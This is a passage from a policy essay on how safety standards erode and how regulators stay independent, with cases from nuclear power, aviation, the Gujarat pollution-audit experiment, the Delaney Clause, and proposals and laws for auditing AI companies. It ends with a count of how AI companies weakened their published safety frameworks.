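Those swings can also make a standard stricter. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Obama administration issued tougher rules in 2016 for blowout preventers, the devices that seal an oil well in an emergency. The first Trump administration relaxed some of them in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened them again in 2023. Among other changes, the 2023 rule again required companies to send data on equipment failures directly to the regulator, removing the option to send it to a third party instead.

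However, a standard that rises and falls protects people less than a constant standard at its average level would, because applicants can choose when to apply. Suppose strict and lenient governments alternate every four years, and companies file two reactor applications under each strict government and eight under each lenient one. If all succeed, four in five reactors will have met only the lenient standard, although it applied for half the time. A company that expects a stricter government before its reactor is finished may design for the stricter standard anyway. But a reactor's first license lasts up to 40 years, and Trump's order also directs the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring changes to a design once construction has begun. If that becomes a lasting rule, a later, stricter commission will struggle to correct what an earlier one approved.

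## Which institutions keep a regulator independent and well informed?

A stricter government can't correct an unsafe approval that it doesn't know about. Legislatures can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who else will check the regulator's work and who will pay them. These arrangements matter more in the United States now that presidents can dismiss many commissioners at will.

### Separating promotion from safety

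The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors, and this double role affected its safety work. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, also controlled the safety research budget, and he gave priority to a new type of reactor. In 1972, hearings on emergency cooling revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted systems that its leaders were defending. Congress separated the two roles in 1974, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and nuclear power development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

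Such a split changes B, the benefit of approving in the decision rule. Officials who answer only for safety have less reason to count a delay as a failure than officials who answer for the number of reactors built. But the split doesn't change what officials know or how they are used to thinking. Much of the NRC's staff came from the old commission, and the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island found in 1979 that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Congress also ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, two decades before the agency approved the 737 MAX. A change of mission couldn't fix the FAA's main weakness by then, which was that it depended on Boeing for information.

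Japan's experience is more encouraging. In 2012 it replaced NISA with a regulator outside the industry ministry. In 2024 the new authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its owner couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. It was the first refusal under the rules that followed Fukushima. The disaster had also changed public opinion and the rules, so the separation probably wasn't the only cause. A government can also make a regulator promote its industry again without merging any agencies, as Trump did when he told the NRC to facilitate nuclear power.

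### An investigator with no approvals to defend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents but can't approve or ground an aircraft. Congress created it in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and made it fully independent with a 1974 law. The board publishes its findings and recommends changes, which the FAA may reject.

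This arrangement counters the temptation to defend past approvals. A flaw in an aircraft design that the FAA approved is also a flaw in the FAA's own work. According to the House committee's report on the MAX, the FAA estimated after the first crash that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Officials may have sincerely thought the warning was enough, but they were judging the consequences of their own decision to approve the plane.

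The NTSB does not approve aircraft designs, so it had no approval decision to protect. In 2014 it concluded that Boeing had not designed the 787's battery to withstand the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had failed to notice. In 2019 it criticised Boeing's tests of how pilots would respond to MCAS for leaving out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

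The board mostly learns from accidents, so it can do little before the first one. The FAA can take years to act on the board's advice. In 1996 fuel vapour exploded in the tank of a TWA airliner off New York, killing 230 people. The board soon recommended ways to make the vapour in fuel tanks less flammable, but the FAA didn't issue a rule requiring this until 2008. The president also appoints the board's members, and Trump dismissed its vice chairman in 2025.

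### A second approver

On 11 March 2019, the day after the second MAX crash, China grounded the plane while the FAA assured other regulators that it was airworthy. The European Union grounded it on 12 March. Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested a similarity to the first crash. The FAA grounded it that afternoon, citing the satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

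The FAA said in its defence that it had waited for evidence while others acted on less. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, so safety may not have been its only motive. But the other regulators' decisions meant that passengers in much of the world didn't depend on the FAA's judgement. Requiring a second regulator's approval helps guard against capture and changes of government, because a company that has won over one regulator still has to persuade another.

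The same foreign authorities had let the MAX fly in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's review of the American design, as agreements between governments allowed. Suppose each of two regulators misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If they work independently, both miss it in 4% of cases. If the second regulator accepts nine out of ten of the first one's findings without checking, both miss it in 18.4% of cases, so the second review adds very little protection.

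After the 737 MAX crashes, the European regulator insisted on its own review of the changes to the plane. It let the MAX return to service in January 2021, about two months after the FAA did. Repeating another regulator's checks takes time and money, so governments sign agreements to avoid it. They can limit the extra work by repeating only the checks on new or critical features. A second approver also needs leverage, such as control over a market the company wants to enter or, for port inspectors, the power to detain a ship.

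### Funding outside critics

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed that a public-interest group should join the company and the regulator as a third party. They called this tripartism. The group would have three powers:

- access to all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with the company;
- the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

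A company that had captured the regulator would also have to capture the group or risk exposure. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the group could be captured, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its role.

Some of the best evidence on groups that represent people at risk comes from workplaces with unions. David Weil's *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) found that American safety inspectors were more likely to visit unionised workplaces, examined them more closely and imposed higher penalties. But the study measured enforcement, and the effect on injuries may be smaller. Union members also see the hazards every day and pay dues. The future victims of an unsafe reactor have no such organisation, so a group that represents them needs other funding. California requires utilities to pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to its decisions on utility rates, but Congress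 has barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from paying groups that intervene in its licensing cases.

Outside groups don't always want stricter standards. AIDS activists, for example, protested at the FDA to demand faster access to experimental drugs. A legislature that funds outside critics therefore has to decide which interests the regulator is neglecting.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

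A regulator also depends on the people who collect its evidence, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who hires them. The state's pollution board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that otherwise looked strict. An audit team could take on only 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor for false reports.

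In interviews for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) learned that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. They estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

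With the board's cooperation, they studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly chose about half for a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
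3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 73% of their readings for airborne particles at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

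The results across all pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates, were:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system, which assigned auditors to plants instead of letting plants hire them, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at its assigned plants than at plants that had hired it. This suggests that the system changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

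A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and air pollution changed little.

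The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Honest audits gave plants a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on what it learned.

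### What the experiment can't settle

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks. Reported pollution levels jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. They tentatively estimated that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. But the trial lasted only two years, and they warned that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they were checking.

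Pollution is also unusually easy to re-check, because another team can return to the same chimney ten days later. Nobody can measure the chance of a reactor meltdown that way, but a second team can repeat many of the tests behind an approval, including simulator tests of pilots and tests of whether an AI model gives dangerous help with biology. For such tests, the experiment is strong evidence that the company under review shouldn't choose and pay the tester.

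### Private regulators for AI

Several proposals for AI would have private organisations do much of the checking. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the outcomes that regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose among several and switch. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that this system would regulate.

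Proponents of a market for regulation see two weaknesses in current approaches. Governments lack the technical skill to turn broad goals into tests for AI, and industry standards leave decisions about public values to people whom voters can't remove. They argue that a market would give engineers and investors a reason to develop better tests, while elected governments kept control of the goals. For example, a panel of government-appointed experts might license only testing firms whose methods give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons.

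*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit AI companies about once a year. A certified company would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to deciding how far the maker of a general-purpose technology should be liable for what its users do.

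Under both proposals, the AI company chooses its checker and can switch to another. Under Hadfield and Clark's, the company also pays the checker's fees. This looks much like the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but both proposals include a safeguard against leniency. In Hadfield and Clark's system, a private regulator must achieve outcomes set by the government to keep its license, so it is supposed to compete only on cost and convenience. In Ball's, a certifier that ignores violations can lose its license, and all its clients then lose their legal protection. This would give even a careful company a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

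### Would the checkers compete on leniency?

A private regulator profits from leniency if the extra business outweighs the added risk of losing its license. Suppose a license is worth $50 million, and leniency attracts an extra $5 million of business a year. Leniency is then unprofitable only if it makes the government more than ten percentage points likelier to revoke the license each year.

Punishing private regulators only after disasters is a weak deterrent to leniency. Suppose a strict regulator approves 20 AI models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that year. A lenient one also approves 20, each with a 1 in 200 chance. The strict regulator has about a 2% chance of at least one disaster that year, and the lenient one has about a 9.5% chance. Even if a regulator always loses its license after a disaster, leniency adds only about 7.5 percentage points to that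 risk. For a license worth $50 million, that is an expected loss of about $3.8 million, which is less than the $5 million the regulator gains by being lenient.

The government therefore has to inspect the private regulators' methods and repeat some of their tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark propose audits and stress tests. They point out that five or ten private regulators are easier to watch than a thousand companies, and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose each other's cheating. They also accept that a government may not spend enough on oversight, and cite the failures of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and of the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

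Few companies develop the most advanced AI, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that an industry of two or three companies couldn't support a competitive market of regulators. Having few clients also gives each client more power over its regulator. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for 473 plants in the first year, or about 11 plants per firm, so most firms could afford to lose one. If three private regulators shared five AI companies of equal size, each would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one could cost it more than half its income.

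Ball would penalize a lax certifier by revoking its license, which would expose every company it covers to lawsuits, including the careful ones. Officials would hesitate to do that if the certifier covered half the industry. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was only somewhat too generous would probably keep its license. He also suggests ways to protect certifiers' independence, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

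A government could keep several private regulators and still remove the reward for leniency. It could assign them to companies at random, pay them from a levy on the industry, and give more work to those whose results held up when someone else repeated the tests. Companies would lose the freedom to choose a cheaper regulator, which Hadfield and Clark count on to drive innovation, but the regulators would still compete for work on accuracy.

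### The California and Illinois laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate the people who check AI. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers. The public can report misconduct, and the state may remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

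CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the second law, which gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how to select and regulate "independent verification organizations". Each organization must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and will report every year to the agency and the legislature.

California was right to regulate auditors before many companies depend on them. But companies will still pay the registered auditors who audit them. CIO Dive, a trade news site, notes that companies could already seek independent testing. The laws make that testing more trustworthy but, according to CalMatters' summary, don't require AI companies to have their models audited.

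Legislators also weakened one of AB 1405's independence rules before it passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also more broadly bans financial, business and employment ties that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. But an auditor who can join the company a week after finishing the audit has a reason to be lenient, just as patent examiners had with firms that might hire them.

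Early versions of SB 813 rewarded companies more for certification than the final law does. In April 2025 the bill would have given a company civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version would only have required courts to presume that the company had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. CalMatters' summary of the enacted law includes neither protection. Companies therefore have less reason to volunteer for certification, but a leniently granted certificate is less likely to protect a careless company from liability.

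Illinois's SB 315 requires audits rather than relying on companies to volunteer, which makes it stronger than a registry alone. But audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, where a plant that didn't submit one could lose its water and electricity, and auditors still filed false reports. If the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, requiring an audit won't remove the incentive to hire a lenient one.

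### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

An evaluator inside a company could learn about failed tests that an outsider would never see, and could ask the engineers what worried them. This would make it harder for companies to choose which results to show. The evaluator could also find dangers from models that a company uses internally before release, which an audit of finished products would miss.

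People with good access to a company don't always report bad news to its regulator. Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that they told the agency about the test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS. The NRC's resident inspectors also work every day at the plants they oversee, but the NRC employs them, so a plant can't fire them for reporting a problem.

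The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so each company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement if the evaluators become inconvenient. Long contact may also lead evaluators to share the company's outlook, as it can with regulators. Outside funding, regular rotation and a fixed term that the company couldn't cut short would help keep evaluators independent. Evaluators would also need a duty to report serious dangers to a public authority that could stop a release. In late 2026, the United States had no AI licensing authority to receive such reports.

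## Which kinds of rule are hard to loosen?

Even when a regulator is independent and its evidence is honest, the form of a rule affects how easily later officials can weaken it. A legislature can write a number or a flat ban into the statute. It can instead impose a broad duty, such as keeping food "safe", and let an agency decide what that means. Or it can leave each case to an official's judgement.

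| | Number or ban in a statute | Broad duty | Case-by-case judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can loosen it | The legislature | The agency | The official handling the case |
| What outsiders can see | A vote | A new rule or policy, if the agency publishes it | One more approval |
| Quiet way around it | Change what counts, how to measure it or whether to enforce it | Reinterpret a key word | Accept slightly weaker evidence than last time |

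Congress set a numerical limit in 1970, when it told carmakers to cut two exhaust pollutants by 90% by the 1975 model year. The deadline slipped to the early 1980s, but only after steps that anyone could see: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted an extension that the law allowed, and Congress voted for further delays. But a numerical limit is effective only for what officials measure. Volkswagen later sold diesel cars with software that made them meet emission limits in official tests, though they exceeded those limits on the road.

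When a law gives a broader instruction, the agency can move the limit itself. A 1962 law allowed cancer-causing drugs for farm animals if "no residue" was found in food. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the FDA decided to ignore residues too small to pose a significant risk. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) reports that the agency proposed a limit of 1 in 100 million for the lifetime risk of cancer in 1973, then chose 1 in 1 million in 1977. The change, which Congress didn't vote on, would raise the expected number of cancers from 2 to 200 if 200 million people faced the maximum risk.

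Case-by-case judgement is the easiest to weaken because no rule has to change. Each approval can be slightly more lenient than the last, as with the shuttle's O-rings, and outsiders would have to compare many files to notice. But case-by-case judgement also works best for new products, because a reviewer can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the law passed.

### The Delaney Clause

The best-known absolute safety rule in American law is the Delaney Clause of 1958. It forbids the FDA to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or large the benefit. Under the earlier decision rule, Congress set the highest acceptable chance of harm at zero, whatever the value of B.

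In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), Judge Mary Schroeder recounts that Delaney was reacting to the FDA's decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress that nobody could yet determine a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance. The FDA's parent department first opposed a special ban, but dropped its objection when a revised text left the FDA free to judge the results of animal tests.

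The clause's supporters assumed that few additives caused cancer and that those few were a serious threat. Better science undermined both assumptions. In the mid-1950s, laboratories usually reported less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide as zero. Later methods were more than a thousand times as sensitive. Of the 60 chemicals the FDA found in a food survey from 1980 to 1982, laboratories in 1955 would probably have missed 39. Researchers also found carcinogens that occur naturally in food. A leading estimate attributed nearly a third of cancers to diet but no more than 1% to additives. As tests improved, the clause came to cover ever smaller risks, though its wording stayed the same.

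### Quiet ways around a ban

Merrill, who was the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s, counts only four times the agency relied on the clause to keep a substance out of food. The clause covered only "food additives", so the agency could narrow it by deciding what counted as an additive. It decided that PCBs, carcinogenic industrial chemicals that had contaminated fish, did not count because they served no purpose in food. It also left peanut butter tainted with aflatoxin, a carcinogen produced by mould, outside the ban, but never announced or explained that position. Both decisions may have been sensible, since banning every contaminated fish or jar of peanut butter would have been very costly.

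When the FDA did try to apply the ban to a popular product, Congress stopped it. In 1977, after a Canadian study found tumours in rats, the agency proposed to withdraw approval for the sweetener saccharin in food. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. Congress blocked the ban for two years and had renewed the block four times by 1988. In 2000 federal scientists took saccharin off their list of suspected carcinogens because the way it caused tumours in rats didn't apply to people, so banning it would probably have been a false rejection.

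In 1986 the FDA openly claimed an exception to the Delaney Clause for trivial risks. It approved two dyes for cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin, although both caused cancer in animals and a 1960 version of the clause prohibited approving such dyes. The agency estimated the lifetime risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the first dye and 1 in 9 million for the second. Even if 250 million people had used the first, the expected number of cancers would have been at most about 0.01. In 1987 a federal appeals court accepted that such risks were trivial but ruled that the law made no exception for them. Merrill points out that the FDA's interpretation would have left the clause with no effect of its own, because the general safety rule already excluded additives with more than a trivial risk.

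### An exception for negligible risk

The EPA, which sets the limits for pesticides in food, tried the same approach. The clause applied to a pesticide only if processing concentrated it above the level allowed on the raw crop, as drying grapes into raisins can. This affected perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides, according to *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* by the environmental campaign group EWG.

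In October 1988 the EPA published a list of pesticides it had found to cause cancer and announced that it would tolerate those with a negligible risk. The Los Angeles Times (1993) explains that this meant no more than a one-in-a-million chance of cancer from 70 years of exposure. The EPA admitted that the government had enforced the clause literally until then.

The agency had a serious argument that a strict ban could remove a fairly safe pesticide while farmers went on using a more dangerous one. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report had found that whether a pesticide became concentrated during processing might have little to do with how dangerous it was. The best reply is that small risks add up. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that EPA officials thought the strict rule might ban at least 32 pesticides. If 250 million people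 each faced a one-in-a-million risk from each of the 32, they would suffer about 8,000 extra cancers over 70 years, or 114 a year. But about 100 million of those people would develop cancer anyway, and the replacement pesticides might be worse.

Opponents petitioned the EPA in 1989 to withdraw its approval of four of the pesticides, and sued when it refused. In July 1992 the appeals court ruled against the agency. Judge Schroeder found the wording clear and noted that Aramite, which had prompted the clause, was itself a pesticide. She acknowledged that critics thought the law unwise, but concluded, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct." The Supreme Court let the decision stand.

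Even then, the EPA was slow to comply. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1994 that the agency had proposed to revoke the processed-food limits for the pesticide uses named in the case. But it had not revoked the matching limits for raw food, even though its own policy required it to.

### Congress replaces the ban

After the ruling, Congress had to choose between a wave of bans and a new law. In 1994 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Pesticide War Cease-Fire* called the standard for carcinogens "impossibly strict". In 1996 Congress unanimously passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that residues now had to meet a standard of "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The law gave no general figure for an acceptable cancer risk, but a House committee said it expected the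 EPA to keep using one in a million. Congress thus gave the agency roughly the exception that the court had refused.

The new law was also stricter in several ways. The EPA had weighed the health risks of residues on raw food against the benefits of using the pesticide. It now had to apply the health standard to both raw and processed food, protect infants and children, and count exposure from other sources and from pesticides with the same toxic effect. For existing limits, Congress allowed an exception if a pesticide prevented a greater danger to consumers or a serious disruption of the food supply, but it capped the lifetime cancer risk at twice the safe level. Resources for the Future's *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* predicted that manufacturers would rarely, if ever, use the exception.

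The 1996 change isn't erosion as defined here, because Congress made it openly and in response to better knowledge. It weakened protection for the small share of uses that the clause had covered and strengthened it for many others. It also replaced a fixed ban with a broad duty, so a later EPA could try to raise the one-in-a-million limit without a vote in Congress, though it would have to defend the change in court.

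The ban still applies to other additives, but even an absolute ban can go unenforced for decades if nobody presses the agency to apply it. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed drugs because it caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the clause left it no choice, although the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats doesn't occur in humans and the available evidence didn't show a risk to people. It had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 but acted on food only after a petition in 2022.

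The history suggests that a rigid rule lasts longest where people can easily do without what it bans. Food companies can replace a red dye, but diabetics wanted saccharin and farmers wanted their pesticides, and Congress responded to both. Legislators can also narrow the Delaney Clause's ban without repealing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would exclude "common food ingredients" sold before 1958, and substances derived from them, from the definition of a food additive, so the clause would not apply to them. The bill would also require companies to notify the FDA of many ingredients that they now judge safe themselves. Supporters call it a pragmatic modernization, while critics fear it would lock in existing weaknesses, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *FRESH Act of 2026 explained*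 (2026).

### Promises not to go backwards

A legislature can also leave a standard flexible but restrict how a government may loosen it. A non-regression clause commits a government not to fall below its existing level of protection. The 2020 trade agreement between Britain and the European Union forbids either side from lowering its environmental protection below the level in place at the end of that year in a way that affects trade or investment.

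That condition leaves a large gap, because weakening a rule can lead to injuries without affecting trade. The United States faced a similar condition when it complained under a Central American trade agreement that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. In 2017, seven years after the first formal request for talks, a panel found enforcement failures at several workplaces but ruled that the United States had not proved a sustained pattern that affected trade.

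Britain also has a domestic version in the Environment Act 2021. A minister who introduces a bill on environmental law must declare that it won't reduce existing protection, or say that they can't make that declaration. In 2025 the government made the declaration for a planning bill, and the Office for Environmental Protection, an independent watchdog, publicly disagreed. The government then amended the bill, but the declaration would have achieved little without someone to check it.

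A non-regression clause can also preserve a mistake. If the United States had signed one covering pesticides in 1992, another country could have objected when Congress dropped the zero-risk rule. A clause that applied to the overall level of protection might have allowed Congress to trade the rule for other protections, but it could also let a government hide one serious loss behind several small gains.

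### Licences that run out

If a licence expires, the company has to prove its case again on current evidence. How well this works depends largely on whether the product can stay on sale when the review is late. From 1972 the EPA had to re-register older American pesticides under current standards, and in 1988 Congress set a deadline of 1997. The Congressional Research Service reports that by September 1995 the agency had dealt with only about 30% of the active ingredients and expected to need until 2004. Manufacturers could keep selling a product during its review, so they had little reason to hurry. A 1996 law set a goal of reviewing each pesticide every 15 years and required the EPA to suspend a product if its maker failed to take steps to supply the data on time.

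European pesticide approvals expire, but officials can extend them. When the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022, the European Commission extended it for a year because the safety review wasn't finished. Letting it lapse would have penalised companies for the regulators' delay. Expiry can also remove safe products. In the United States, experts warned that about 1,000 pesticide uses on minor crops might disappear, often because sales were too small to pay for new tests.

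### Changes in public, with reasons

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. The EPA announced its 1988 exception in the government's official journal, which gave opponents a decision to challenge. A court rejected the FDA's 1977 rule on animal drug residues because the agency had made changes without inviting comments on them.

Publishing a proposed change helps protect a rule only if somebody objects. In 1973 the FDA proposed to allow selenium, a nutrient linked to cancer in laboratory animals, in livestock feed. According to Merrill, this was the first time the agency had knowingly approved adding an animal carcinogen to food despite the Delaney Clause, yet nobody filed a formal objection or sued. Officials can also avoid the procedure, as they did with aflatoxin. AI companies have likewise changed their safety policies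 without announcing the changes.

Publication also delays good changes. In 1985, twelve years after its first proposal on animal drug residues, the FDA was still publishing revised versions. An agency that learns a rule is too strict has to go through the same steps as one that wants to please an applicant.

### Explaining a reversal in court

In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the traffic safety agency had not justified the reversal, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The agency issued a new requirement the following year. However, the Court does not require much justification. In a 2009 broadcasting case, it held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that those reasons are better than the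 old ones.

An agency can also present a change as a scientific finding, which judges are less willing to overrule than a reading of the law. In the case of the two dyes, the Justice Department reportedly insisted that the FDA's commissioner withdraw his statements that they caused cancer. The court dismissed the withdrawal as a last-minute manoeuvre. It would have found it harder to overrule the agency if the agency had taken that position from the start.

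Lawsuits take time, and the EPA's exception lasted nearly four years before the court rejected it. Judges can also block stricter rules. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos because the agency hadn't adequately justified it, and the agency took until 2024 to ban the only type still being imported.

### Treaties

A treaty can restrain a later government because other countries have a say in any exception. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to phase out the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for critical uses approved by the treaty's members. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to about 37% of its 1991 consumption. It had to keep justifying them, and by 2016 they had shrunk to about 1%. The treaty worked well here, though it set no limit on using methyl bromide to fumigate goods for quarantine.

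The restraint has legal limits. In 2006 a US appeals court held that US courts could not enforce the members' decisions on exemptions. A government can also leave the treaty with a year's notice, although it has to do so openly.

Treaties can also keep a rule too strict. A 1961 drug treaty put cannabis in its strictest category, alongside heroin. In 2019 the World Health Organization recommended removing it from that category, and a United Nations commission agreed in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25. By then many countries had allowed its medical use.

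## Have AI safety standards already weakened?

At most AI companies, the nearest thing to an approval standard is a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. The company itself writes the policy, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the text.

The frameworks have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). But a company can rewrite an inconvenient commitment instead of breaking it. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and justify the change.

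### Counting the changes

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of the frameworks of 12 AI companies. Seven of the companies had published at least two versions. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company.

Zhu split each framework into commitments, meaning statements that bind the company to a practice, however loosely. He then recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment in the next version, or moved it elsewhere, and he listed any new ones. He ignored rewording unless it changed the substance, such as what triggers a duty, who must act or whether the company "will" or only "may" do something. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, he counted it as weakened.

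Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere, and the other 76 became stronger. Weakened, removed or moved commitments made up most of the changes in nine of the 12 pairs, and their overall share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

The companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a gain, the gains outnumber the losses by 249 to 230. But a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta. A simple count also gives every commitment the same weight, so Microsoft's decision to review its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as the loss of a promise not to release a dangerous model.

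Zhu also checked each change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. He asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The results for the other eight were:

| What happened to the commitment | Number | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|
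| Weakened | 148 | 101 (68%) |
| Removed | 31 | 23 (74%) |
| Moved elsewhere | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |
| Added | 151 | 94 (62%) |
| All changes | 392 | 252 (64%) |

The last column combines 134 changes where the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction, and 118 (30% of all changes) that it didn't mention at all.

In its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The 2025 version made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but it dropped a figure from one of them. The earlier definition had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as its example of a dangerous acceleration. In March 2025, Meta replaced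 its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The new file no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones. Meta was more open in 2026, when its changelog stated that "high" risk models had moved from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations".

Companies failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. This gap comes from vague announcements, since companies left out similar shares altogether (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance). The pattern suggests vagueness about bad news more than outright concealment, though Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

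The counts also depend on judgement. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. The other coders were all versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, one of the companies he studied. They agreed closely on whether and how a commitment had changed, but less on whether the company had announced it. The finding that commitments weakened is therefore much more reliable than the figure for unannounced changes. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of weakenings moved only from 77% to 75%, while the share of changes that companies never mentioned fell from 53% to 30%.

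### A low bar to begin with

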